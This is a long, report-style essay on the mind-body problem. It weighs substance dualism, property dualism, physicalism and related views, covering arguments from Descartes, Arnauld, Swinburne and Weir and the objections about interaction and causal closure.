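# Is consciousness a property of biological structure, or is the self a soul placed in a body?

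## What is being asked, and the terms needed

The question "why was I born as this person, now?" belongs to the philosophy of mind, which studies what minds are and how they relate to bodies. Someone who asks it is puzzled that, of all the people who have ever lived, this one is them, even though they usually know how a child came to be born to these parents in that year. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher, was astonished to find himself "here rather than there", and asked "Who has put me here?" Thomas Nagel, in a passage that the philosopher Martin Glazier quotes, wrote that his being Thomas Nagel "seems accidental", as if the subject he really is might just as well have viewed the world from another person's position. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2020), answering a similar question from a member of the public on a philosophy website, wrote that others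 had felt the same puzzlement, and that it is very hard to explain to someone who does not already feel it.

There are two broad responses. Pascal's wording fits the one in which somebody or something put a self into a body. If that is what happened, "why this body?" is a fair question, like asking why a passenger got a certain seat, and it has an answer even if nobody will ever know it.

The other response is that experience is something the body does, like breathing or digestion, so there was never a separate self to assign to a body. One respondent on the website Ask a Philosopher (2020) compared the questioner to a leaf on a tree, a unique collection of molecules with its own history. The respondent added that if your parents had conceived on a different day, a sibling would exist instead of you.

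### Substance, property and the other basic terms

Philosophers usually state this disagreement with the words "substance" and "property". A substance is a thing that can exist in its own right, and a property is a way that some thing is. For example, a car is a thing, and a dent in its door is a way the door is, bent inwards at one spot. When a mechanic hammers the door flat, the dent stops existing, but the car loses no parts. Nobody asks where the dent was before the collision, or why this dent went to this car rather than the neighbour's. One can ask why the car has a dent, and the answer will be about the collision.

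The example only shows what the words mean. People who believe in a separate self think it is more like the driver than the dent, because the driver existed before getting in and can get out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) distinguishes two traditional senses of "substance", an independent thing that can exist by itself and a single, unified thing that persists through time. Plato and Descartes apparently thought the mind was a substance in both senses, but one can accept either without the other. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, for instance, argues that the subject is unified and immaterial but does not claim that it could exist on its own. In this report, "substance" means a thing that can exist by itself, unless otherwise noted.

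*Consciousness*, or *experience*, means that there is something it is like for a creature to see, feel or think. The phrase "something it is like" is famous from Nagel's work. There is something it is like to have a toothache, but a tooth itself presumably has no experience. In everyday speech, "consciousness" can also mean being awake or being aware of oneself, but those senses are not at issue here.

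The *self* is whatever the word "I" refers to when a person uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* avoids the word "self" because people often use it without any clear meaning and sometimes use it for an unchanging, immaterial subject. Defining the self as such a subject would decide the dispute in advance. The definition used here leaves the question open, so a person who thinks she is an animal and a person who thinks she is a spirit can both talk about the self and disagree about what it is.

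A *soul* is a non-physical thing that has the experiences and could in principle exist without the body. Dean Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, notes that believers in the soul differ on whether a person has a soul or simply is one. If I am a soul, I could in principle lose my body and still be whole, but if I am a compound of soul and body, losing my body means losing part of myself. Aristotle used the Greek word translated as "soul" differently, to mean the organisation of a living body.

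The last two terms are *type*, a kind of thing, and *token*, one instance of that kind. David Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving his daughter a note with "remember" written once and "homework" written three times. The note has two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens. The distinction also applies to states of mind. "Pain is common after surgery" is about a type, since no single pain is common, while the ache in one patient's knee this morning is a token. Two tokens can be exactly alike and still be distinct, as when two cars each have a dent of the same shape. An account of why human beings are conscious concerns a type. Someone who asks "why am I this one?" is asking about a token, and may feel that the account doesn't answer the question.

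### Three questions that people run together

- **What is consciousness?** Is the feeling of pain a physical state of the brain, something non-physical that accompanies the brain state, or a state of a soul?
- **What am I?** When I say "I", do I refer to an animal, a brain, a soul, or something else?
- **Why am I this individual?** Given everyone who exists, why is this one me?

Answers to the question "what am I?" vary more than most people would guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity lists seven main proposals:

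1. We are biological organisms.
2. We are material things made of the same matter as an organism but distinct from it, because different conditions govern how long each lasts.
3. We are temporal parts of animals, related to the organism as a childhood is to a life.
4. We are spatial parts of animals, such as brains.
5. We are souls, or compounds of a soul and an organism.
6. We are collections of mental states.
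7. There is nothing that we are, because we do not really exist.

No proposal commands a consensus, or even dominates.

If someone proved that experience is only brain activity, that would count against souls, but it wouldn't rule out most of the proposals on the list. I might be the whole animal, its brain, or the stream of experiences the brain produces. If surgeons separated the brain from the rest of the animal, these proposals would imply different answers about which part was me.

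Settling what I am also leaves open what consciousness is. If I am an animal, the pain I feel could still be either a physical property or a non-physical one. Writers in the early Buddhist school called Abhidharma were dualists about experience, dividing the world into fleeting events, some fundamentally mental and some fundamentally physical. But they denied that there is any enduring soul, and so rejected the lasting self that most dualists want to defend.

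The questions partly depend on each other. Someone who believes they are a soul can hardly also believe that experience is only neural activity, since the soul is supposed to be what has the experiences.

The remaining question is why I am this individual. Stephen Priest (2024) writes that even when all the empirical facts are in, nobody has yet raised the question of why this particular human being is you. The respondent who compared people to leaves explained why a certain organism exists, and Priest could accept that whole explanation. A critic will reply that once the organism is explained there is nothing left to ask, because that organism is you and could hardly have been anyone else. But the critic needs an argument for this, because it does not follow merely from the claim that experience is a property of the brain.

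Belief in a soul gives the question a clear meaning, "why did this soul go to this body?", and perhaps an answer, such as God's choice. But it does not settle the question either, because the questioner can then ask, "Of all the souls there are, why am I this one?"

### How the positions arose

Plato (c. 429–347 BCE) distinguished an invisible soul from a visible body and argued that the soul lives through a series of bodies. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, a person likewise moves to another body at death, as he earlier moved from childhood to youth. For anyone who believes this, it makes literal sense to ask how a self came to its present body.

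Aristotle (384–322 BCE) identified the soul of a living creature with the form that organises its matter, and he denied that this form can exist apart from that matter. He made a partial exception for the intellect, and commentators still disagree about how far the exception goes. Well into the modern era, most Western philosophers held a theory derived from Plato's or Aristotle's.

René Descartes (1596–1650) gave the idea of a separate self its modern form. He argued that mind and body are two distinct substances, the mind characterised by thought and the body by extension (taking up space). Earlier Western philosophers had mostly based their case for an immaterial mind on the intellect's power to grasp abstract truths. Descartes also counted sensations, such as pain, as thought, so they too belonged to the mind. This is why the modern debate is mainly about experience and much less about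 reasoning.

In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who opposed Descartes's view, still called it the "official doctrine". Papers by U. T. Place in 1956 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959 then identified sensations with brain processes. The philosopher David Papineau attributes the timing to science. He argues that by the middle of the century there was clear evidence that physical causes account for physical events even inside living bodies, which left no bodily events for a non-physical mind to cause. But from the 1980s Frank Jackson, David Chalmers and others argued that experience involves properties beyond anything in physics, though they did not argue for a soul. Jackson later became a materialist, and Chalmers has since said he prefers substance dualism to property dualism.

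### The main positions

A *substance dualist* believes that the self or mind is a non-physical substance joined to a physical body. A *property dualist* believes that there are only physical things, but that some of them have non-physical mental properties. In *Property Dualism*, Elly Vintiadis describes this as one fundamental kind of thing with two essentially different kinds of property. In the car example, the property dualist agrees that experience is more like the dent than the driver, but believes that no physicist's description of the metal would capture this dent. So experience could be a property of the brain without being physical. A *physicalist* believes that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by what is physical.

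*Functionalism* is the view that what makes something a pain is its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to. Any material that filled the role would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dualism gives the example of hurricanes, which do not all share one detailed physical make-up and which meteorologists identify more by what they do than by what they consist of. Physics therefore has no term that could replace "hurricane" as "H2O" can replace "water", but every particular hurricane is still a purely physical event. In the same way, each individual (token) pain could be a physical event although no single physical type matches the type *pain*. Some writers also call this "property dualism", which causes confusion because it is only a claim about vocabulary and a physicalist can accept it.

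A *biological naturalist* holds that consciousness is a biological feature that living brains produce. The name comes from the philosopher John Searle. Recent authors add that the living material matters, as well as its organisation.

| Position | The soul | The brain | Could the self have had another body? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substance dualism | Exists, and is the self or part of it | Usually acts on the soul and responds to it, but does not itself have the experiences | Yes on Plato's version; less clear where the soul is more closely tied to its body |
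| Property dualism | Not needed | Has non-physical properties, such as pain, as well as physical ones | Depends on what the self is |
| Physicalism | Does not exist | Its physical states are, or fix, experience | No if the self is the organism; perhaps if the self is the brain |
| Functionalism | Not needed | Matters for what it does; another material could do the same | Often yes, if the self is a pattern that another body could carry |
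| Biological naturalism | Not needed | Produces experience as a living organ | Usually no, if the self is this living organism |

The rows overlap. Most functionalists are physicalists, but a soul could fill a causal role too, so functionalism alone does not exclude souls. The table also omits some views, such as panpsychism, which holds that the things physics describes are partly or wholly mental in their basic nature. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51% accepted or leaned towards materialism (another name for physicalism) about consciousness, 22% dualism and 8% panpsychism. The dualism figure combines people who believe in a soul with people who accept only non-physical properties. Those who believe in a soul are probably the smaller group, since many philosophers this century have thought that property dualism deserves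 to be taken seriously and substance dualism does not, though some reject that ranking.

The entries in the last column are hedged because they depend on what the self is, while three of the positions are mainly about what consciousness is. "Another body" is also ambiguous. It can mean having had a different body from the start or moving to a different one now. A person could consistently accept one and deny the other. For example, she might think that she could only have begun as this embryo, but that surgeons could one day move her into somebody else's body by transplanting her brain.

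## The case for a self that is separate from its body

Philosophers who defend the soul today mostly argue about whether one thing could exist without another, and seldom appeal to scripture. In *Are We Bodies or Souls?*, a review of the Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne's book of the same name, Nagel noted that contemporary discussion often treats substance dualism as "an obsolete historical curiosity". He added that even unpersuaded readers can be grateful to Swinburne for explaining its appeal.

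Rickabaugh and Evans (2017) argue in *Neuroscience, Spiritual Formation, and Bodily Souls* that belief in souls comes from awareness of oneself from the inside and from metaphysical arguments. They are replying to the view, sometimes held by critics, that people believe in souls because they cannot see how a brain could think. The best known of the metaphysical arguments is Descartes's.

### Descartes's argument

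It appears in the sixth and last part of Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), after he has argued that God exists. In steps:

1. I can clearly and distinctly conceive of myself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and of my body as a thing that takes up space and does not think.
2. God could make anything exactly as I clearly and distinctly conceive it.
3. So God could make me exist without my body.
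4. If one thing could exist without another, they are two things.
5. So I am distinct from my body, and could exist without it.

The argument in the Sixth Meditation is about what could exist, whatever anyone doubts. People often confuse it with a worse argument, that I am not my body because I can doubt that my body exists but cannot doubt that I exist. This fails because what I can doubt depends on what I know. You can be certain that your neighbour lives next door and doubt that the burglar does, even if your neighbour is the burglar.

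Step 4 is hard to fault. Nothing can exist without itself, so if I really could exist without this body, I am not this body. But being distinct from my body doesn't make me non-physical. Descartes himself said that a man's arm is distinct from the rest of his body, and an arm is physical. To show that I am a soul, he also needs the description of me in step 1 as something that takes up no space.

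An atheist will object to God's role in step 2. Descartes wrote that it does not matter what power does the separating, and a modern defender can drop God and claim simply that whatever we clearly conceive is possible. But people often seem to conceive of impossible things. A mathematician can imagine an unproved conjecture being true and imagine it being false, and one of the two is impossible. Descartes could answer that such imagining is not clear and distinct. That protects step 2 but makes step 1 much harder to establish, because I now have to know that my conception of myself is clear and distinct.

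Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian who read the *Meditations* before publication, attacked this step of the argument with an example from geometry. A triangle inscribed in a semicircle, with the diameter as one side, has a right angle opposite the diameter. Someone may know this for certain without knowing Pythagoras's theorem, and may even deny that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. If he reasons as Descartes does, he will say that he clearly conceives of the triangle as right-angled without that property, and wrongly conclude that God could make a right-angled triangle that lacks it. Arnauld argued that Descartes could likewise know for certain that he thinks and still be wrong to suppose that nothing bodily belongs to his nature.

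Descartes replied that leaving something out of a thought is different from denying it. The man can think about the triangle without thinking about the squares, but he cannot clearly understand the triangle as *not* having the Pythagorean property. But Descartes said he could understand the mind while denying that it has any property of bodies. He also thought Arnauld asked for too much by requiring "adequate" knowledge of the mind. Descartes took this to mean knowledge of every property the mind has, which he said only God could be sure of having. He said it was enough to understand the mind as a "complete" thing, one with the attributes needed to exist by itself.

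The distinction between leaving something out of an idea and denying it is sound, but it probably doesn't save the argument. Arnauld's imaginary student also thinks he can deny the theorem, and he can't tell from his own thinking that he has made a mistake. Descartes needed a way to tell a real exclusion from one that only seems clear. Calling the mind a complete thing doesn't give him one, because it assumes that the mind could exist by itself, which is what he set out to prove.

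Descartes had another reason besides conceivability for believing in an immaterial mind. Cottingham (2021), in *Swinburne's Hyper-Cartesian Dualism*, points out that Descartes also concluded that no physical mechanism could do the thinking, because none could have enough parts to produce the range of things people say in "all the contingencies of life". So Rickabaugh and Evans are not entirely right about him, because part of his case did rest on what he thought matter could not do. Cottingham notes that we now know the cerebral cortex has over eighty-five billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections, which makes this part of the case much less persuasive than it was in 1641.

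### The sailor and the ship

In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes argued that mind and body are so closely "intermixed" that they form a unity. He denied that he was merely lodged in his body "as a pilot in a vessel", because a pilot finds out about damage to the hull by looking at it. If Descartes were related to his body in that way, he would observe a wound without feeling pain, and when his body needed water he would simply know it, without the confused sensation of thirst.

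Arnauld warned that Descartes's argument for distinctness proves too much, because it leads back to Plato's view that a human being is a soul that uses a body. Descartes rejected that description. Cottingham cites a letter of January 1642 in which Descartes insisted that a human being is a genuine entity in its own right. He used the example of a hand, which is complete when considered alone and incomplete when considered as part of a body. He never explained what the union of mind and body consists in, beyond saying that it is unlike a sailor's relation to a ship.

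The idea of a soul placed in a body simplifies Descartes's view. He held that much of what we feel, such as hunger and pain, comes from the union of mind and body, so a mind without a body would have a very different life from ours. But on his view mind and body are still two things, and one could exist without the other. Someone who agrees with him can therefore reasonably ask why God joined this mind to this body.

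### Swinburne's version

Swinburne has defended a repaired version of the argument since the 1980s. Swinburne (1996), in *Dualism Intact*, sets it out in logical notation, using the year in which he first wrote it. Let

- *p* = In 1984 I exist and am conscious.
- *q* = At the very end of 1984, my body ceases to exist.
- *r* = During 1984 I have a soul.
- *s* = In 1985 I exist.

With ◇ for "it is logically possible that", the premises are:

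1. *p*
2. ◇(*p* & *q* & *x* & *s*), for every consistent proposition *x* that describes 1984 and is compatible with *p* and *q*.
3. Not ◇(*p* & *q* & not-*r* & *s*).

Swinburne argues that I am conscious, that I could outlive my body whatever else was true in 1984, and that I could not outlive it without a soul. He supports the last claim with the general principle that a thing continues to exist only if some of its stuff does. For example, a desk after two o'clock is the desk that stood there before only if some part of it is the same. He allows for gradual replacement, as when a sapling grows into an oak and exchanges all its atoms, but if my whole body disappears in an instant, there is no time for that, so some other part of me must continue to exist if I am to survive.

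If having no soul were compatible with *p* and *q*, then "I have no soul in 1984" would be a permitted value of *x*, and by premise 2 I could survive with neither body nor soul. Premise 3 rules that out, so *p* and *q* entail that I have a soul. But what happens to my body at the last instant of the year can hardly affect whether I had a soul during the year, so *p* alone entails it. Since I am conscious, it follows that I have a soul.

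The argument is valid, and the dispute is mainly about whether I could outlive my body *whatever else was true*. Alston and Smythe, in *Swinburne's Argument for Dualism* (1994), grant that a person could survive without a body, but they consider the proposition "I am purely material in 1984". If I am purely material and my body disappears, nothing of me is left, so premise 2 is false for that value of *x*. Swinburne can avoid this objection only by excluding that value on the ground that a conscious person could not be purely material, which is what he is trying to prove.

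Alston and Smythe suspect that the argument is attractive because of a confusion. A bachelor cannot be married while he is a bachelor, but this doesn't mean he can't marry. Similarly, nobody can be purely material and survive without a body, but it doesn't follow that a person who is in fact purely material could not have had a soul and survived.

Swinburne answers that what a thing is made of is part of what it is, whereas being unmarried is not part of what a man is. He borrows the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a wooden lectern, which could not have been the same lectern if it had been made of ice from the start. Likewise, he argues, if I am only matter, then I am necessarily matter and could not exist without it. But he holds that I could exist without it, so I am not only matter.

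This deals with the bachelor but raises another problem. If what I could survive depends on what I consist of, I cannot discover it just by telling a consistent story. Somebody who has not touched the lectern can imagine that it is wood or that it is ice, although one of these is impossible. Alston and Smythe remark in a note that saving the argument this way would require Swinburne to revise his conception of possibility as the absence of contradiction. A physicalist can agree that I might exist without a body in that sense and still believe that I am one. If "possible" instead means "compatible with what I really am", the physicalist has no reason to agree that I might. This is probably the most serious problem for the argument.

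Swinburne responds that a thought experiment shows what a conscious person can survive, and each of us knows that we are conscious persons. This argument works only if all conscious persons can survive the same things. Perhaps a ghost could survive without a body but an animal could not, even though both would be conscious.

The philosopher William Hasker made a related complaint, that no well-informed person would accept premise 2 without already accepting the conclusion. Swinburne (1998), in *The Modal Argument is Not Circular*, replied that seven-year-olds who read fairy stories can follow the thought experiments without any concept of a soul as he defines it. He also pointed out that some philosophers accept premise 2 but reject premise 3, such as those who think a person could travel by teletransporter.

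The reply shows that people can accept something like premise 2 without believing in souls. However, a child who agrees that she might turn into a ghost has not agreed that she might do so *whatever she consists of*. Swinburne recalls professional philosophers who granted him all the premises and then took back their agreement as he went through the argument. They may have noticed how much "whatever else was true" covers, though their retreat could also be read as stubbornness. Swinburne admits that he will not convince anyone who is surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true. An undecided person is easier to convince, but she should first want to know what she consists of.

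In the later *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne (2021) tries to show that each of us does know this. He calls a word or phrase an "informative designator" if knowing its meaning is enough to know what it takes to be the thing it refers to. "The tallest building in London" is not one, because I can understand the phrase without knowing which building it is. He argues that "I" is an informative designator, and that I can therefore see, by reflecting on it, that I could go on thinking even if my body suddenly ceased to exist. He thinks reports of near-death experiences help to support this, because we understand what patients mean when they describe leaving their bodies, whether or not they really left.

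Cottingham thinks Arnauld's objection applies here too. When I say "I", I cannot pick out the wrong person, so in that sense I know *who* I am, but this doesn't tell me *what* I am. He compares this to recognising a naval signal flag by its red cloth without knowing what part the flag plays in the signalling system. Robinson (2021), in *The Revival of Substance Dualism*, shares Swinburne's belief in a simple mental substance but says the revised argument does not quite reach its conclusion, and prefers to start from personal identity.

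Swinburne finds it plausible that a law of nature makes each human foetus give rise to a soul at some stage of its development. But he argues that no law could determine *which* soul, because there are countless possible souls and nothing in the laws could link a particular foetus to your soul. So on his account, it makes sense to ask why you have this body, but science could never answer the question.

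### From non-physical properties to a non-physical thing

The philosopher Ralph Weir makes a different argument in *The Mind-Body Problem and Metaphysics* (2024), directed against property dualists, who believe in non-physical experience but not in souls. Alex Moran and Alin Cucu (2024) both explain and criticise the argument in their reviews of the book.

Many property dualists rely on the claim that we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically just like us but without experience. Weir asks them to conceive of the reverse, a "ghost world" that contains all our experiences and nothing physical. If being conceivable shows that zombies are possible, it should show that ghosts are possible too. We can also conceive of a world that contains only one ghost, with all of your experiences. Weir defines a substance as something that could exist without anything over and above itself. The ghost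 fits this definition and has no physical properties, so non-physical substances are possible.

Moran is inclined to grant all of this, but he points out that the possibility of a soul does not show that one exists. To connect the two, Weir uses the principle that exact duplicates do not differ in what is possible for them. If something in the actual world consists of just your experiences, it duplicates the ghost and so must be a substance too. A property dualist can deny that any such thing exists, and say that a person or a brain has both physical and mental properties, but the mental ones do not make up a further object. According to Moran, Weir therefore needs another principle, that properties which make up a thing in one possible world make up a thing wherever they occur. Moran is right that this is not obviously true, and a property dualist who thinks of pain as something like a dent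 will see no reason to accept it.

Weir's argument is stated without "I", so it avoids the objection that I might not know what I am. But for the same reason, it doesn't establish that I am the non-physical substance. Cucu reports that Weir claims only that there is at least one such substance for each individual. Cucu thinks this is too modest, because the substance's experiences must belong to somebody and the substance itself is the only candidate.

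### The unity of experience

Suppose I see a flash of lightning and hear a dog bark at the same moment. I have one experience that includes both. If a deaf person saw the flash and a blind person heard the bark, neither would have that experience, however close together they stood. Some dualists argue from this to a soul:

1. One subject has the sight and the sound together.
2. If one part of a brain had the sight and another part had the sound, nothing would have both.
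3. If a single part had both, that part would be the subject, and the same problem would arise for its own parts.
4. So the subject has no parts.
5. Anything in the brain that could plausibly be a subject has parts. So the subject is not physical.

Descartes gave an early version of the argument from the unity of the mind. In the Sixth Meditation he wrote that he could distinguish no parts in his mind, that the whole mind willed and perceived, and that losing a foot would take nothing from it. Bodies, he wrote, are always divisible, and he thought this difference alone would be enough to prove that mind and body are distinct. Rickabaugh and Moreland develop the idea at length in *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023), beginning with what they call the "Anti-Distribution Argument". In an interview for the American Philosophical Association's blog (*Recently Published Book Spotlight*, 2023),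 they say that standard physicalism cannot explain unified experience, and that the best explanation is "a true unity, a substantial soul".

The obvious physicalist reply is that the list of options omits the brain as a whole, which might have the experience even though no part of it does. Similarly, a car can carry a family across a country, though none of its parts can do that alone. The dualist will answer that we understand how a car's parts work together to move it, but nobody understands how separate neurons produce one view of a scene. This is a fair point, but it is mostly the familiar difficulty of explaining any experience physically. A property dualist could accept it and still say that the brain is what has the experience.

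Descartes's own evidence is weaker. Failing to notice parts in my mind doesn't show that it has none, since I don't notice my neurons either. Physicalists can accept that losing a foot takes nothing from the mind, because they hold that we think with our brains. It is also unclear how much a soul would explain. A soul without parts might see and hear without experiencing the two together, so simplicity alone doesn't seem enough to explain unified experience. Rickabaugh and Moreland discuss an objection from the philosopher Tim Bayne that they label "explanatory failure". Cases of surgically divided brains raise the further question of whether one person's experience is always unified.

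Another argument is based on the self's unity over time. When I remember enjoying an ice cream yesterday, I don't have to check that the person who enjoyed it was me, whereas if I find the word "here" in an old letter, I may have to work out which town the writer was in. This can seem to be because the self is basic, and nothing further makes it the same self from one day to the next.

*Me, Again* (Ismael 2010) offers another explanation, using an example from the philosopher John Perry. The people of Z-land never travel and never talk to outsiders. Their forecasts, such as "rain today, sun tomorrow", name no place, yet everybody takes an umbrella on the right day. All their reports happen to concern Z-land, so they don't need to identify it. Ismael thinks that "I" works similarly. My "I"-thoughts link up with one another and never with yours, so I can combine them without any idea of what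 a self is. These links determine what counts as the same self. If she is right, my never needing to check is no evidence for a simple soul. Her account concerns thoughts at different times, though, and doesn't explain how the flash and the bark belong together.

### Minimal dualism

Some dualists first defend a weaker claim. Rickabaugh and Evans define *minimal dualism* as the view that the self and its body are distinct entities. *Significant minimal dualism* adds that the self is an agent that can affect the physical world and be affected by it. They hold that Christian dualists are committed to at least this much.

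Rickabaugh and Evans present both as forms of the view that we consist of soul and body, but the definitions mention nothing non-physical. Someone who thinks she is her brain could accept them, because a brain is distinct from the body it belongs to and affects the world. So could someone who thinks she is a material thing that shares all its matter with an organism but would last for a different length of time. The definitions also leave open whether the self could exist without its body.

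Rickabaugh and Moreland call their view Mere Substance Dualism. They told the Blog of the APA that a person consists of a physical body and a soul, which is a fundamental, immaterial substance. In their view, the person could exist without the body but not without the soul, which has the person's mental life and unifies it.

The difference between Mere Substance Dualism and minimal dualism matters when someone asks, "Why do I have this body?" Under Mere Substance Dualism, she is asking how an immaterial thing came to have a particular body. The self and the body are still two things under minimal dualism, but if the self is a brain, the answer is only that this brain grew inside this skull.

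## The objections to a separate soul

If I am a soul, or partly one, then something immaterial has to interact with one particular body. When I decide to stand up, my legs straighten, and when somebody treads on my foot, I feel it. Most objections to the soul are about this interaction. Critics who raise them accept that the idea of a soul makes sense, but question whether a soul could do what dualists say it does.

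### Elisabeth's question

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, whose family was living in exile in The Hague, wrote to Descartes in May 1643, two years after the *Meditations* appeared. She wanted to know how a soul that is only a thinking substance can set a body moving. In Jonathan Bennett's version of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), her reasoning is roughly this:

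1. How a thing moves depends on how hard something pushes it, on the manner of the push, or on the surface and shape of whatever does the pushing.
2. A push requires contact, and only an extended thing has a surface or a shape.
3. Descartes's soul has no extension and cannot touch anything.
4. So it is hard to see how the soul could move the body.

Descartes answered that we have separate basic notions for the body (extension), the soul (thought) and the union of the two, and that we go wrong when we explain one through another, as when we ask how the soul pushes the body. He compared the soul to weight. Many philosophers of the time believed that a rock's weight was a real thing, distinct from the rock, that carried the rock towards the centre of the earth. They did not imagine the weight pressing on the rock like a hand, and they had no trouble understanding the theory. Descartes thought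 the theory was false, but that people could follow it because they already knew, from their own experience, what it is for a soul to move a body.

Elisabeth did not see why a false theory of weight should persuade her that an immaterial soul can move a body. If Descartes's physics was going to disprove that theory, she wrote, this was a better reason to think that nothing immaterial can push a body. She would find it "easier to concede matter and extension to the soul" than to accept his account. Janssen-Lauret, in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*, treats this as Elisabeth's own tentative proposal that the soul might be extended.

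In his next letter, Descartes said that we learn about the union of soul and body from the senses and ordinary life, and that meditation only makes it obscure. He added that the mind cannot clearly conceive their union and their distinctness at once, since it would have to conceive them as both one thing and two. This admission was awkward because his main argument for the soul relied on clear conception as a guide to what is possible, and he now had two conceptions that he could not hold together. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sides with Elisabeth in the title of his 2023 blog post, *Elisabeth of Bohemia 1, Descartes 0*.

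She won the exchange about weight, but the premise she began with, that one thing moves another only by pushing it, did not last the century. In Newton's physics, the sun attracts the earth without touching it. In *Problems with the “Problems” with Psychophysical Causation*, McKay also uses a baseball that breaks a window to illustrate a general reply to anyone who asks *how* the soul moves the body. One can describe the steps between the throw and the breakage, but if the steps are finite in number, each must cause the next directly, with nothing in between. A dualist can say that the last event in the soul causes the first event in the brain in the same direct way. This reply seems right, so the lack of a mechanism is not a good reason to call interaction impossible.

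### Whether physical causes are enough

The modern objection is that the soul has nothing left to do. Here is one way to set it out:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. When I raise my arm, the arm's movement is a physical event with a cause.
3. So it has a sufficient physical cause.
4. If my soul caused it as well, it had two separate causes, each enough without the other, like a man whom two assassins shoot dead at the same instant.
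5. That does not happen every time somebody acts.
6. So my soul did not cause the movement.

The opening premise is the *causal closure* of the physical world. McKay quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim as saying that if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, "then it has a physical cause" at that time. Kim's version is weaker than the premise above because it leaves out the word "sufficient". It allows that a soul and a brain might each supply part of the cause of a movement, just as two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the physical cause is always sufficient.

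The evidence for that claim comes from the record of science. An arm rises because muscle fibres contract, the fibres contract because a nerve releases a chemical, and the nerve releases it because an electrical impulse arrives. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the impulse by the flow of charged atoms across the nerve's membrane. Nobody tracing such a chain has found a neuron that fired without a physical cause. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk, whose argument McKay discusses, generalises from cases like these. He argues that scientists have repeatedly found physical causes for physical events and no other kind, so they probably won't find another kind in the cases they have yet to study.

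McKay calls this argument very weak, because past success does not show that success will continue. He adds that dualists have their own arguments for the soul, which give them a reason to expect the pattern to break, and that science already has trouble explaining the origin of life and the fine-tuning of the physical constants. These examples have little bearing on the brain, since neurons could have only physical causes even if God chose the constants. A more relevant problem is that nobody has traced all the causes of a single human decision. Physiologists have studied neurons only one at a time or in small groups, a tiny part of any brain. They have good evidence for closure in those parts, and extending it to the whole brain relies on there being no sign to the contrary. Scientists often make this kind of inference, though it can be wrong.

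Critics sometimes say that a soul would violate the law of conservation of energy by adding energy to the brain. McKay points out that the law applies only to systems that nothing outside affects, and dualists deny that the brain is such a system. But dualists who believe the soul acts on the brain are still making a claim that instruments could test. If souls add energy, a sufficiently precise measurement of a working brain would show a surplus. If they add none and only influence events that physics leaves to chance, then over many decisions those events should depart from the frequencies that physics predicts. No instrument has detected either effect, though hardly anybody has looked.

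A dualist can also accept causal closure and say that the soul experiences what the brain does without affecting the brain. Few have wanted to, because it would mean that the pain of a burn doesn't make anyone pull their hand away.

The argument from causal closure counts equally against property dualism. If pain is a non-physical property of the brain, and physical causes are enough to move the hand, then the pain does not move it either. So the argument, if it works, supports physicalism and gives no reason to prefer non-physical properties to souls.

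### Which soul moves which body

Kim thought the old worry about how souls and bodies interact had little force until someone turned it into an argument about particular souls. Brenner (2024), in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, agrees that this is the best way to put the objection. In Kim's example, somebody fires two guns, A and B, at the same moment, and two men, Adam and Bob, die simultaneously. Gun A killed Adam and gun B killed Bob, rather than the other way round, because of where everything was. Gun A was pointing at Adam, and its bullet followed a path that ended in him.

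Suppose two souls are in exactly the same state, each willing its left arm to rise, and the left arms of two exactly similar bodies then rise. If souls are outside space, they have no positions or paths to connect them to particular bodies, so something else must determine which soul raised which arm. Saying that each soul moves its own body is circular, as Biola University's *Why Does My Soul Act on My Particular Body* explains, because on this view a body is mine because my soul acts on it.

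Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, sets out the argument in these steps:

1. If two things differ in what they can cause, they also differ in some other way, either in what they are like or in how they are related to the things they affect.
2. If souls move bodies, two exactly similar souls can differ in which of two exactly similar brains they can move.
3. Souls have no relation to brains that could account for this difference.
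4. So souls do not move bodies.

Kim argued that no relation could pair a soul with a body, because the relation would have to be spatial or very like it, and souls cannot be in space. He thought that putting them there would either lead to absurdities or turn them into physical things. Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn, whose version of the pairing requirement Shiller cites, questioned both parts of this argument in 2011. The gun example shows that space settles which cause goes with which effect when the causes are guns, but not that nothing else ever could. It is also not obvious that an immaterial thing cannot have a location. Physicists treat an electron as being somewhere although it has no measurable size, so a soul might be where its brain is without taking up any room there.

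McKay prefers to say that each soul stands in a basic relation to one body, which nobody can explain in other terms. If a physicalist asks why certain minds are paired with certain bodies, the dualist may answer, "They just are." Kim complained that a word such as "united" "merely gives a name to a mystery". McKay responds that explanations of spatial relations also come to an end somewhere. That is true, but distance helps explain many other things. For example, the distance from gun A to Adam also helps explain how long the bullet took to reach him and how loud the shot sounded to him. The union of soul and body explains only the pairing that dualists introduced it to explain.

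Shiller thinks the problem is worse inside the brain. To pick up a cup of tea, my soul would have to excite some neurons and leave their neighbours alone, and a moment later affect a different set. The neurons that control the hands do not differ systematically on the inside from those that control the feet. They do different things because they have different connections. A basic tie between my soul and my brain might explain why I cannot move your arm, but it would not explain how a decision to lift a cup reaches the right few among billions of nearly identical cells. Shiller concludes that interaction is implausible, not that it is impossible. He grants that God could arrange it all, though the arrangement would have to be extensive, and he calls this answer "perfectly adequate" for people who already hold the right beliefs.

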